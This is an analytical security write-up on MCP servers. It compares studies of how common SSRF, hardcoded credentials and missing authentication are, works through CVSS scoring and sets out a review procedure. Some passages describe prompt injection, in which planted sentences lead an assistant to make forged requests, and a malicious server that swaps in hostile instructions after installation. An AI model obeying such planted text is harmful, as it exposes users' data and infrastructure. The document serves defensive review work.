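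| Exposed secrets | 0.63% | 17,022 agent skills | Hardcoded credentials that reviewers confirmed | Chen and colleagues |

### Where the 30% and 36.7% come from

Equixly published its figure in March 2025, four months after the protocol's release. Its researchers had spent a month testing "some of the most popular" servers, but the article doesn't give the number. It lists command injection at 43%, unrestricted URL fetching at 30%, access to files outside the intended folder at 22% and other problems at 5%.

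Equixly's percentages add up to exactly 100%, which would be an odd coincidence if they were shares of servers, since one server can have several flaws and another none. They may instead be shares of the flaws Equixly found. In that case, 30% of the flaws were SSRF, and the share of affected servers is unknown.

BlueRock's figure has a clearer denominator. According to *Old Bug, New Delivery*, the company scanned over 7,000 publicly exposed servers in early 2026 and found 36.7% "potentially vulnerable". The post doesn't explain what the scan looked for. Flagging every tool that accepts a URL could produce a figure this high, but it would also count tools that properly check the address.

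People also tend to drop the word "potentially" when they repeat the figure. The next sentence of the same post refers to "over 2,500 vulnerable servers", which is 36.7% of 7,000. Bishop Fox uses the heading "Systemic SSRF Across 2,500 MCP Servers".

### A census of published code

Kraishan tried to cover every server in the official MCP registry, where anyone can publish one. The registry had 21,643 entries in August 2026. Of these, 17,190 gave a usable GitHub address, and Kraishan obtained code for 14,353 (66.3% of the registry). Another 2,548 pointed to repositories that no longer existed. Kraishan excluded servers without code from the percentages instead of assuming they were clean.

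Most of these servers are obscure, and 7,156 of them had no stars from GitHub users. Many listed servers may have no users. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) analysed 8,401 projects from six marketplaces and classified over half as low-value or abandoned. A percentage of listed servers is therefore a poor guide to the servers people use, because an abandoned experiment counts as much as a server with a million downloads.

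The scanner flagged 191 servers for fetching a URL without validating it. Some of these alarms were false, so Kraishan multiplied the count by the scanner's precision, measured by hand on a sample of findings:

```
observed share:      191 / 14,353             = 1.33%
precision:           30 / 42                  = 0.714
expected real cases: 191 × 0.714              = about 136
corrected share:     136 / 14,353             = 0.95%
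```

The paper gives a range of 0.75% to 1.10% for the corrected share. It says this range combines the uncertainty in the count and the precision, but the numbers match the uncertainty in the precision alone. Including both gives roughly 0.7% to 1.2%.

### Why 0.95% is roughly a lower bound

The correction removes the expected false alarms but does not add an estimate of the faults that the scanner missed. The scanner read at most 40 files from each repository and covered only Python, JavaScript and TypeScript, so it would have missed any fault in a fetch tool written in Go.

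The calculation also tends to underestimate the number of affected servers, because it applies the scanner's precision on individual findings to a count of servers. A server with three flagged requests is affected if at least one of the flags is correct, which is more likely than any particular flag being correct.

The bound is rough because one person judged the 42 findings and may have been too generous. That person reviewed only the code, and nobody ran the servers to test whether an attack would work. The 0.95% is therefore a cautious estimate of the share of servers that fetch URLs without a check, some of which may be hard or pointless to attack.

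The rate also depends on which servers are counted. The 14,353 servers include some that can't have an SSRF fault, such as those that only do arithmetic. The share among servers that fetch URLs must therefore be higher than 0.95%, but the census doesn't report it.

### Padilla's live servers

Padilla started from running servers instead of code. In four rounds in July 2026, Padilla gathered addresses from eleven sources, including package registries, MCP directories and internet search engines, and confirmed 640 different servers. In May the search engine Censys listed more than 21,000 public MCP addresses, so the 640 are a small part of what was online. Padilla ran the full set of tests on 414 servers. The others rejected the test requests, replied in an unexpected format or went offline.

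The tests raised an SSRF alarm on 29 of the 414 servers, or 7.0%. Padilla reviewed only the more confident alarms by hand, so some of the 29 may be false. Excluding missing authentication, the paper lists 275 cases of a server showing a particular type of weakness, but Padilla verified and reported only 68 vulnerabilities. If SSRF alarms were confirmed at the same rate, about seven servers would remain, or 1.7%. This estimate is rough because the paper doesn't divide the 68 by type and some real faults may have gone unreported.

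The sample also includes only servers that accepted connections without a login. Developers who require a login may be more careful with their tools too, so the rate among all live servers could be lower than 7.0%. However, a live test can find faults in servers written in any programming language, even when their code is private.

The census and the audit probably have few servers in common. Only 35.9% of the registry's version records list a remote address, so much of the code Kraishan scanned runs on users' machines, where Padilla's tests couldn't reach it. The gap between 0.95% and 7.0% doesn't mean either study is wrong.

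### Lacking OAuth and lacking authentication

Of the 414 servers audited, 380 (91.8%) lacked OAuth, including any that require a fixed token or API key. Padilla distinguishes lacking OAuth from lacking authentication in a note to one table, but in the discussion calls this "the 91.8% rate of unauthenticated servers".

The comparable figure from Zhou and colleagues is 69.55%, the sum of servers with a fixed token or API key (29.00%) and those with no authentication (40.55%). Much of the remaining gap is probably due to Padilla's sampling method, which left out many OAuth servers. Padilla excluded servers that answered the first request with an authentication error, as servers that enforce OAuth from the start would do.

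Padilla's third round gives a better figure for servers with no authentication. Of the 464 servers confirmed in that round, 106 (22.8%) let callers use tools without credentials. This is well below the 40.55% in Zhou and colleagues' survey, perhaps because that survey couldn't detect servers that require a token only for tool calls. The two teams also searched for servers in different ways.

Kraishan's scanner instead looked for code that listens on every network interface, explicitly turns authentication off or accepts requests from any website. It found at least one of these in 1,373 servers. Correcting for a precision of 30 in 42 leaves about 981, or 6.83%.

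These patterns don't show whether a running server has a login, and the total includes local stdio servers, which don't normally need one. So the 6.83% is not an estimate of how many servers accept calls from anyone.

Before correction, 11.14% of servers, or about one in nine, have at least one high-severity finding. Kraishan's conclusion describes this as the share that exposes an unauthenticated surface, but high-severity findings also include command injection and forwarded tokens. The corrected share with any high-severity finding is about 7.6%. Neither figure counts SSRF or secrets, which Kraishan rates as medium severity.

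Whether a study counts servers whose only problem is missing authentication can greatly change its total. TrendAI's *Stars Don’t Save You* flagged 5,832 of 9,695 servers (60%), but 3,573 of these had no problem except missing authentication, which the researchers considered too minor to count by itself. Excluding them reduced the total to 2,259 (23%). The exclusion is reasonable for a local server that nobody else can reach, but it hides a serious fault in a remote server that can run commands or read private data.

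### Secrets in servers and skills

Kraishan's scanner flagged 99 servers for insecure handling of secrets. Correcting for a precision of 16 in 42 leaves about 38, or 0.26%. This probably understates the true figure more than the SSRF estimate does, because undecidable findings were counted as false, which probably affects secrets most. The scan also found a few credentials that appeared to be live, and Kraishan reported them to the companies that had issued them.

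Chen and colleagues found hardcoded credentials in 107 of 17,022 agent skills (0.63%). That is more than twice Kraishan's rate, but the two studies' methods differ too much for the gap to show that skill authors are more careless.

Broader definitions give much larger numbers. Yan and colleagues flagged 10.4% of servers for printing or logging apparent secrets, and Oliveira and Fiser found a recommendation to store keys in a plain-text file in 48%. Only the smallest figures are for keys that a developer published in the code.

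### Totals for all kinds of vulnerability

Several well-known figures combine many types of fault, so they can't show how common any of these three weaknesses is. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, June 2025) studied 1,899 open-source servers. According to Kraishan, it found general vulnerabilities in 7.2% of them, which would be about 137 servers.

Li and Gao collected 67,057 servers from six registries in June and July 2025 and reported 833 as vulnerable. They scanned code from only four of the registries, where they extracted tools from 31,058 listings, so the rate is 2.7%. Dividing by all 67,057 servers gives a misleading 1.2%. The rate by registry ranged from 1.2% in MCP Store to 4.44% in mcp.so. Some listings led to the same repository, so the 833 may include the same server more than once.

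Kraishan suggests that the difference between 7.2% and Li and Gao's result may come as much from the detectors as from the servers. That seems likely, given how much precision varies between scanners. Both studies also cover servers from mid-2025, before the official registry had its first entries.

A more recent estimate, from Oliveira and Fiser's *Hunt Them All*, wrongly applies a rate for reported vulnerabilities to repositories. They had an AI agent search about 19,000 repositories. It reported 17,558 vulnerabilities, which a second pass reduced to just over 15,000. They took a random sample of 2,287, had another model filter it, and confirmed 93 by hand, or 4.1%. Applying that rate to the 19,000 repositories, they estimated that about 770 were vulnerable, with a range of 3.1% to 8.6%.

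But 4.1% is a share of reports, not repositories. Applied to 15,000 reports, it gives about 610 real vulnerabilities, in at most 610 repositories, or about 3.2% of repositories. That is near the bottom of the published range, but it excludes any real vulnerabilities that the filtering model wrongly rejected.

The same low confirmation rate casts doubt on the 422 SSRF issues in TrendAI's count of 9,695 servers. They would affect at most 4.4% of the servers, and TrendAI describes the affected servers as having "confirmed security issues". However, the issues came from the search in *Hunt Them All*, in which people confirmed only 93 reports of any kind. Zha and colleagues, by contrast, warn that their own total of 27,123 reports from 10,121 servers doesn't measure how common confirmed vulnerabilities are.

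The studies also differ on how often weaknesses occur together. In Kraishan's census, 1.9% of servers had two of the scanner's eight types of finding, and 0.06% had three. TrendAI recorded 2,054 cases of missing authentication among its 2,259 servers with other problems, so nearly all of those servers may have had missing authentication as well. Most of the difference is probably due to how missing authentication was defined, since TrendAI counted the absence of a login and Kraishan looked for visible signs of exposure. Neither study reports how many servers had SSRF, an exposed secret and missing authentication together.

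### What goes with more findings

A user who can't read code might choose a server with many stars. Kraishan found almost no correlation between a server's stars and its number of findings (0.008, where 1 would be a perfect match). But popular servers tend to be larger, and larger servers have more findings. Among servers of the same size and age, the odds of a high-severity finding were about one-fifth as high for a server with 1,000 stars as for one with none.

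Size had the clearest effect in this model. Servers with 2.7 times as many files had nearly twice the odds of a high-severity finding, and servers 2.7 times as old had 38% higher odds. Archived projects also had higher odds. Recent maintenance and a declared licence made no clear difference. Together, these characteristics explained very little of the variation between servers.

Part of the effect of size may come from the scanner, because more code gives its patterns more chances to match, correctly or not. The model predicts only high-severity findings, most of which concern open network access, so it doesn't show whether SSRF faults or hardcoded keys in particular are more common in large or old servers.

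Kraishan also sorted the servers into ten equal groups by number of stars. The second-lowest group had the highest rate of high-severity findings, 18.6%, and the top group had the lowest, 7.5%. So many servers have no stars that the two lowest groups must consist entirely of them, so popularity can't explain why their rates differ. This rules out Kraishan's suggestion that servers in the second-lowest group have enough visibility to attract users but too little to attract reviewers.

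The way a server connects was more informative. Of the 308 servers that declared SSE, a network transport the protocol has since deprecated, 136 (44.2%) had a high-severity finding. The rate was 12.3% for the current HTTP transport and 9.3% for servers with no remote address. Servers whose registry entries had silently changed between versions also had more findings.

TrendAI reached a similar conclusion about popularity with a different detector. The average number of issues per server hardly changed with stars, and verified servers had nearly as many as unverified ones. More development activity didn't lower the number much either. Since most of the issues were unconfirmed, this mainly shows that the number of scanner alerts has little to do with popularity. Even so, neither study supports treating a high star count or a verification badge as a substitute for a review.

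### Figures a careful reader can quote

These figures describe mid-2026 and give every server equal weight, whether it has a million users or none.

The defensible range for SSRF is about 1% to 7%, provided each figure is reported with what it measures. About 1% of the registry servers with available code fetch URLs without checking them, which probably understates the true share. In Padilla's audit, about 7% of live servers were flagged, though the confirmed share is probably lower. The 30% and 36.7% figures are company claims about possible exposure, not rates of confirmed faults.

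Surveys of live remote servers suggest that 23% to 41% lack authentication. The 91.8% figure applies only to OAuth. About 7% of registry code shows signs of open network access, but this is a separate measurement and shouldn't be averaged with the others.

The best figures for hardcoded credentials are about 0.3% of registry servers and 0.6% of agent skills. The server figure covers insecure handling of secrets more generally, and both figures are more likely to be too low than too high.

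## How does a security review turn a finding into a judgement of risk?

A security review has to decide whether a specific version of a server is safe to run with its own settings, network and callers. An operator can't infer this from the share of servers that have a fault. Scanner output, which Kraishan calls "a risk indicator, not a verdict", is only the starting point for the review.

### Why these weaknesses suit a review

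SSRF, hardcoded credentials and missing authentication are all faults in a program's code or settings. In the example server, a reviewer can point to them on lines 5, 1 and 10 respectively. Each has a known repair, which the reviewer can check by repeating the original test. Each also has a CWE number and can be rated on the same severity scale, so two organisations can compare their findings.

Prompt injection is much harder to assess. If a tester plants 300 hostile sentences and the model ignores them all, the success rate for similar sentences could still be about 1%. An attacker who made 100 attempts at that rate would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and a real attacker doesn't have to use similar sentences. Shen and colleagues list reliance on a model's own safeguards as a threat, because attackers can write inputs that get past the model's filter. Passing a test therefore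 doesn't show that the fault is absent. A new version of the model could also change the result, even if the tool stays the same.

An address check can also pass a test and still be faulty. INCIBE recorded one in auth-fetch-mcp that missed one spelling of the machine's own address. But a reviewer can test every known spelling and back up the check with a firewall rule on the address itself, whereas nobody can list every sentence that might persuade a model.

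### One SSRF finding, two scores

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) turns a description of a fault into a score from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, a reviewer rates the fault on eight metrics. Four cover how hard the attack is, one covers whether the damage spreads beyond the faulty component, and three cover the harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability. Scores from 4.0 to 6.9 are medium, scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are high, and scores of 9.0 or above are critical.

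Suppose a reviewer finds the unchecked fetch on line 5 in two places. A company runs one copy in Amazon's cloud, open to the internet, with the older metadata service and a role that can read customer files. A developer runs the other on a laptop over stdio, where the only internal service the fetch can reach is a test website with nothing important on it.

| Metric | Public cloud server | Local tool |
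|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | Network: anyone on the internet can call the tool | Local: the server accepts no network connections, so the attacker depends on the user's own assistant |
| Attack complexity (AC) | Low: an ordinary tool call is enough | Low: the attack needs no unusual conditions |
| Privileges required (PR) | None: the server has no login | None: the attacker needs no account on the laptop |
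| User interaction (UI) | None | Required: the user has to ask the assistant to read a hostile page |
| Scope (S) | Changed: the fault is in the server, but the attacker gains access to the cloud account | Unchanged: the same user controls the tool and the test site |
| Confidentiality (C) | High: the stolen credentials open customer files | Low: the attacker could learn a few unimportant details |
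| Integrity (I) | None: the role can only read | None: the tool sends only GET requests, which normally change nothing |
| Availability (A) | None | None |
| Score | 8.6 (high) | 3.3 (low) |

Reviewers write these choices as short strings: `AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N/S:C/C:H/I:N/A:N` for the cloud server and `AV:L/AC:L/PR:N/UI:R/S:U/C:L/I:N/A:N` for the laptop. Each letter has a fixed weight, and the calculation runs like this:

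```
exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI
  cloud:   8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85  = 3.887
  laptop:  8.22 × 0.55 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62  = 1.835

impact, when only confidentiality suffers
  cloud:   7.52 × (0.56 − 0.029)             = 3.993
  laptop:  6.42 × 0.22                       = 1.412

score, rounded up to one decimal place
  cloud:   1.08 × (3.887 + 3.993) = 8.510    → 8.6
  laptop:  1.835 + 1.412          = 3.247    → 3.3
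```

The cloud server's impact and total use different constants because the scope changes. In that case, the full formula also subtracts a small correction, which makes no difference here.

Line 5 is identical in both copies, so the whole difference comes from the deployment. Strictly speaking, CVSS base metrics describe a fault regardless of where the software runs, and separate environmental metrics let an operator choose the values again for a particular deployment. Both sets give the same two numbers here.

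Recalculating the cloud score shows how much each control would help. If the operator only added a login, the score for an attacker with an account would be 7.7. An attacker without an account could still plant a sentence, which would work if a user had the assistant read it, and that route scores 7.4. If the operator instead hardened the metadata service so that forged requests could reach only minor information, the score would fall to 5.8, and a sound destination check would remove the finding.

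Reviewers could reasonably dispute two of the choices for the laptop. The hostile page comes from the internet, so some would choose "network" as the attack vector, which raises the score to 4.3. Others would rate attack complexity as high, which lowers the score to 2.5, because the model may ignore the planted sentence. CVSS 3.1 has no metric for how likely a model is to follow such a sentence.

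A score also depends on what the reviewer can prove. Padilla gave the epwforge fault a high rating based only on timing evidence, but rating the confidentiality impact as high would require evidence that the metadata service would release credentials.

### Published scores for the same weakness

Published scores for SSRF in MCP software mostly range from 5.3 to 9.2. OffSeq's *Server-Side Request Forgery in ahujasid blender-mcp (CVE-2026-10662)* gives 5.3 to a server for the 3D-modelling program Blender. The score for mcp-fetch-server, whose address check attackers could bypass, is 9.2.

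Grafana Labs' *Grafana MCP server-side request forgery via X-Grafana-URL header (grafana_api_request)* (2026) explains why the flaw scores 9.1. Grafana is a program for monitoring computer systems, and its MCP server let a caller name the destination of a request in a header. The caller could also choose the request's method, path and body, and read the response. Grafana Labs therefore rated the confidentiality impact as high and also counted some harm to integrity and availability. Rapid7's entry for a flaw in Spring AI's mcp-security, which scores 6.5, rates the confidentiality impact as low, probably because the forged requests happen during OAuth discovery, where the attacker doesn't normally see the response.

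A vulnerability can score high even if an attacker has to log in to exploit it. According to Corgea's *Azure MCP Server has Server-Side Request Forgery issue*, an attacker needed authorization to exploit Microsoft's server for its Azure cloud, but the vulnerability still scored 8.8 because the attacker could gain further privileges.

A score is also hard to interpret without its CVSS version and the string that records the choices behind it. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-19040* (2026) scores one SSRF fault 2.1 in CVSS 4.0, 6.3 in version 3 and 6.5 in version 2. OSV's *CVE-2026-10662* (2026) gives the Blender fault a second score, 2.1. Its string ends in `E:P`, which means that proof-of-concept attack code exists but there are no known attacks. Without that ending, the same choices give 5.3, so the two databases probably agree about the fault itself.

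Kraishan rates SSRF and insecure secrets as medium and unauthenticated network exposure as high, while the SSRF cases in Padilla's audit reach critical. These ratings don't conflict, because Kraishan gives each class one fixed rating, while Padilla's "critical" is the highest severity among 29 servers. Kraishan rates a class high if it offers a direct path to compromise when reachable, and medium if it weakens isolation or confidentiality. Neither rating can replace a score for a particular deployment, since the cloud example is more severe than medium and the laptop example is less severe.

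### What the frameworks ask for

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks, has a beta version of a top ten list for MCP. MCP01 covers secret exposure, including hardcoded credentials, and MCP07 covers insufficient authentication and authorization. None of the ten entries mentions SSRF by name. The closest is MCP05, on command injection, whose description includes API calls that an agent builds from untrusted input.

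*MCP-NET-01*, part of the community MCP Security Standard, instead treats SSRF as implied in OWASP's MCP07. MCP07 is a poor fit, because a planted sentence can cause SSRF through a user's assistant even when the user is properly authenticated. A reviewer working only from OWASP's list could easily miss the fault on line 5.

The taxonomy from Shen and colleagues, MCP-38, does name SSRF, and so does a list of ten risks that Padilla wrote for the audit. However, all three lists use similar labels for different things:

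| Weakness | CWE | OWASP | Shen and colleagues | Padilla |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSRF | CWE-918 | No entry (closest is MCP05) | MCP-09 | MCP04 |
| Hardcoded credentials | CWE-798 | MCP01 | MCP-02 | MCP07, if a reply or log reveals them |
| Missing authentication | CWE-306 | MCP07 | MCP-01 | MCP08 |

"MCP07" could therefore mean a missing login or a leaked key. In the taxonomy by Shen and colleagues, MCP-07 is command injection. Including the CWE number in a report avoids this confusion.

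Shen and colleagues also give remedies for each threat. Those for SSRF match the defences described earlier, but those for MCP-01 are less useful for the example server. Although the MCP-01 entry mentions clients that connect without authenticating, its recommendations are mostly about how a client verifies a server and how a registry checks who is registering. None would add the caller check missing from line 10.

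The NSA's guidance of May 2026 doesn't name SSRF either, but several of its recommendations would limit it, including validating every parameter and denying servers access to internal networks they don't need. It also recommends a filtering proxy for outgoing connections. The proxy is meant to stop data leaking to external destinations, so an operator who followed only that advice could leave the route to internal services open.

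For missing authentication, the NSA recommends that organisations regularly scan their own networks for servers that anyone can use. It also recommends keeping an inventory of every deployed server, with its version, patch history and known security problems. A reviewer needs such an inventory to know which servers to review.

### What a directory listing shows

AI companies check the MCP servers in their public directories, but a listing is weak evidence that a server is free of these three weaknesses. Anthropic gives some servers a Verified label after testing their tools for quality and compatibility, and states that this "isn't a security audit". This wording is more cautious than that of an earlier version of Anthropic's *Connector verification*, which described these servers as reviewed "for quality and security".

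Most new listings in Anthropic's directory get only an automatic scan for policy compliance. Anthropic's checklist for developers doesn't include a test for SSRF or leaked secrets. It rules out any single tool that lets the caller choose between reading and writing methods, as Grafana's tool did. Splitting such a tool in two would satisfy the rule but wouldn't restrict where the requests go. The directory policy requires OAuth for remote servers that need authentication, but doesn't require authentication for every server.

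OpenAI's review concentrates on a server's tool definitions. According to *Remote MCP server review requirements*, OpenAI stores these definitions but not a copy of the server's code. It rechecks the definitions periodically and holds back any changed definition until it passes automated checks. Replacing `safe_get` with a plain `http_get` wouldn't change the definition, so the faulty version would go live immediately.

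OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* prohibit plugins from collecting passwords and API keys, which rules out tools that ask users to type a key into the chat. They also provide a label for tools that can contact arbitrary destinations, but warn that labels don't replace authentication or input validation. `fetch_page` could carry the correct label and still have all three weaknesses.

### A short review procedure

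A reviewer can combine these requirements into six steps:

1. Record exactly what is under review: the version, the package's digest (a fingerprint computed from its contents), the tool definitions, the settings and, for a remote server, the host.
2. Establish who can call the server, what it can connect to and which credentials it can use.
3. Look for the three weaknesses, and confirm each alarm by reading the code or running a test.
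4. Score each confirmed finding for this deployment, then work out what an attacker could do with several of them together.
5. Record a pass, a fail or an accepted risk, and name the person responsible for every open finding.
6. After a repair, repeat the test that found the fault and add tests for known ways around the repair.

The table shows the evidence that would support each result.

| Weakness | Pass | Fail | Accepted risk |
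|---|---|---|---|
| SSRF | Requests to a harmless internal listener fail in every form tested (other spellings, a name that resolves to it, a redirect, DNS rebinding), a permitted page still loads, and no request in the code skips the check | The listener receives a request, or some request in the code skips the check | The tool needs internal services, and the operator has restricted it to a list of them |
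| Hardcoded credentials | The code, its history and the published package contain no working key, and a marked fake key doesn't appear in logs, errors or results during test runs | A service accepts a key found in the code, nobody can show that its owner revoked it, or the fake key leaks | The service that issued the key intends it to be public |
| Missing authentication | A harmless tool call from outside the network fails without credentials, and also with a token meant for another service | The tool runs | The tool offers only public data, and the operator accepts the cost of anonymous use |

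A review needs proof that a key has been revoked, because a deleted key can survive in forks. An accepted risk needs a written reason, the name of someone with the authority to accept it, and an expiry date. If the reviewer can't run a test, the result is unknown and shouldn't be recorded as a pass. FlowHunt's *MCP Security Checklist*, which summarises a minimum standard from OWASP's project on generative AI, similarly requires a control to be both implemented and verified before it passes.

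Some of this work can run automatically whenever a developer changes the code. Kraishan suggests letting a scanner block a change only for types of finding where it is usually right, such as forwarded tokens (a precision of 0.79). Findings that are usually wrong should go through a data-flow analysis before a person sees them. Unvalidated fetches and unauthenticated exposure, at 0.71, fall just below Kraishan's examples, and about three in ten blocks based on them would be mistaken. For secrets, at 0.38, about six in ten blocks would be mistaken, so a team would do better to test whether the key works first.

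### Features reported as faults

A tool meant to forward requests can still have an SSRF fault, though developers sometimes object that the reviewer has reported it for doing its job. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-81091* (2026) concerns a proxy in the inspector of mcp-use, a set of libraries for building MCP software. The proxy is meant to forward requests to a destination that the caller names. INCIBE lists a high-severity SSRF fault in it because it accepted private addresses, names that resolved to them, and redirects it hadn't checked.

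As with fetch tools, the objection is partly valid on a developer's own laptop and much weaker on a shared host. A reviewer can avoid much of the argument by asking the operator, before testing, which destinations the tool needs and who may choose them. Access beyond those limits is a fault even if the developer intended it, and access within them is at most an accepted risk.

### What a checklist can miss

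The community standard's control for SSRF has three live tests. The server must refuse `http://localhost:8080` and `http://169.254.169.254`, and it must accept an ordinary external URL. A server using the naive text check described earlier would pass all three, although a redirect or a different spelling of a blocked address would bypass the check. The standard also asks reviewers to look at the code, which could reveal the problem, but a busy reviewer might run only the tests.

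The same control doesn't apply to servers that can't fetch anything from the network. A reviewer who judged this by tool names could wrongly exempt the CKAN client, whose search tools sent requests to any address the caller supplied.

Scoring findings one at a time can miss the risk they pose together. Grafana scored the SSRF flaw 9.1 on the assumption that the attacker already has some privileges. SC Media's *Grafana fixes critical SSRF flaw affecting Grafana MCP servers* reports a second weakness in the same server, which accepted any session ID in the right format. A caller without credentials could make one up and use it to call tools. If those tools included the vulnerable one, the attacker would need no privileges, and the SSRF score would rise to 9.9.

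A checklist works best as a minimum, with a short written account of who can reach what. Reviewers without a list forget things, and JPMorgan's server had a check on only one of its two fetching tools. But critics of checklists are right that a list of passes doesn't describe a system's risk.

### Who has to fix a fault?

A fault can lie in a development kit, in the author's code or in the operator's settings, and each party can argue that another should fix it. Padilla and Kraishan both put much of the responsibility on defaults. Kraishan wants frameworks to listen only on the local machine by default, to refuse requests from arbitrary websites except during development, and to require an explicit choice to turn authentication off. Padilla wants directories to show whether each server requires authentication, and hosting platforms to warn operators who expose tools that can run commands.

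Rapid7's entry attributes the Spring AI flaw to the framework, because it lacked protections that the protocol's security specifications call for. Fixing the framework helps every application that updates. But a framework's developers can't know which destinations `fetch_page` needs, and Mohiuddin's IETF draft and MCP's guidance both make other parties responsible for some SSRF defences. The tool's author has to call `safe_get`, and only the operator can narrow the cloud role's permissions.

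Server authors may not respond to a report. Padilla reports that some fixed their servers within 24 hours of an advisory, while others did not reply for weeks or had abandoned code that was still running. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-14748* (2026) describes an SSRF fault in the Awesome-MCP-Server collection. The project was told early and attack code is public, but the entry lists no fixed version. Anthropic says, however, that developers in its directory agree to respond promptly to security issues.

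The operator therefore has to act first, whoever caused the fault. The NSA notes that operators can add most of its recommended controls from outside a server, using proxies, firewalls and sandboxes. An operator can block a server's access to internal addresses the day an advisory comes out, then wait for the server's author to fix the fault. If the fix never comes, the operator must either keep relying on the external controls or remove the server.

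This division also helps with reporting. A reviewer who finds a fault in a kit's default should report it to the kit's maintainers, even if it was found in one company's server, because other servers will have it too. The review should still list the fault as open for that company until the company's server passes the test.

### How long does a pass last?

A review covers the version the reviewer saw. The NSA warns that an approved server can often change what it does or which data it accesses without new approval. It cites a demonstration in which a malicious server presented a harmless instruction at installation and replaced it with a hostile one after its second use.

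Kraishan measured how often entries in the official MCP registry change. Of the 21,643 servers, 8,900 had published more than one version. Comparing each version with the next gave these results:

| Change between versions | Servers | Share of the 8,900 |
|---|---|---|
| Any change to the description, packages or remote address | 4,547 | 51.1% |
| A silent change, in which the identifiers stayed the same but the description or destination changed | about 3,610 | 40.6% |
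| A move to a different host under the same registry name | 370 | 4.2% |

The 40.6% is less alarming than it sounds because it doesn't show how many servers began to behave differently. Kraishan counts every rewritten description as a silent change, even if the author only corrected a typo. Descriptions changed on 3,242 servers, about nine in ten of those with a silent change.

It could also miss important changes. The registry doesn't record tool definitions, so a server could add a dangerous tool without changing any information Kraishan compared. A remote server's operator can also replace its code without publishing a new version.

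The 370 host changes matter more for a review, because each sends users' requests to a different address, possibly run by different people. Kraishan thinks most were routine moves, but neither the registry nor an installed client can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

Among the servers that changed, the median time to the first change was zero days. Kraishan concludes that a typical review at installation would describe a server that had already changed the same day. This conclusion holds only for someone who installs a server as soon as it appears. Authors may have made many of these early changes to correct a new entry, and a user who installs the server months later would review the corrected version.

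Silent changes can still help a reviewer decide where to look first. Servers with silent changes had nearly three times the odds of having a high-severity finding. Kraishan suggests that both the changes and the findings may reflect careless development.

Remote servers can also disappear. Padilla confirmed 464 on 21 July 2026, and three days later 193 of them (41.6%) no longer responded as MCP servers. Part of this drop may be a measurement error. Between the two previous scans, confirmed servers more than tripled while candidate addresses grew by only 13%, so the scans probably differed in how well they detected servers. Some servers may also have been offline only briefly.

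A server that disappears after a report may not have been fixed. Padilla points out that the same faulty code can return at another address, with no link to the original report. The review should record such a server as unreachable and keep the finding open. Only nine of the 41 servers that Padilla had rated critical disappeared (22%), so the most dangerous servers seem more likely than others to stay online.

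Pinning keeps a passed review valid for longer. Kraishan recommends that clients store the host and package digest they first accepted, and alert the user if either changes. A local server with a pinned digest keeps running the code that the reviewer read, provided its dependencies are also pinned. With a remote server, the client can pin only the host, so the operator can still change everything behind it.

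OpenAI's and Anthropic's directories treat a change of host more strictly than the registry does. OpenAI requires a new submission if a server's hostname changes. Anthropic says that when a provider updates the address in its listing, existing connections in Claude keep using the old one until users add the server again. Neither rule triggers a review when only the code behind the address changes.

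A reviewer should therefore attach conditions to a pass. Any change to the digest, host, tool definitions, or the server's network access, cloud role or login settings should reopen the review. For a remote server whose code the reviewer can't see, the operator can repeat the harmless live tests on a schedule and rely more on firewalls and narrow permissions.

Even a server pinned to one version in an unchanged deployment needs a date for its next review, because knowledge of attacks changes. Version 0.17.0 of mcp-atlassian blocked private addresses, and a reviewer who tested it in February 2026 without trying DNS rebinding could have approved it. The advisory describing that bypass came out in July, after which the same code would have failed review.
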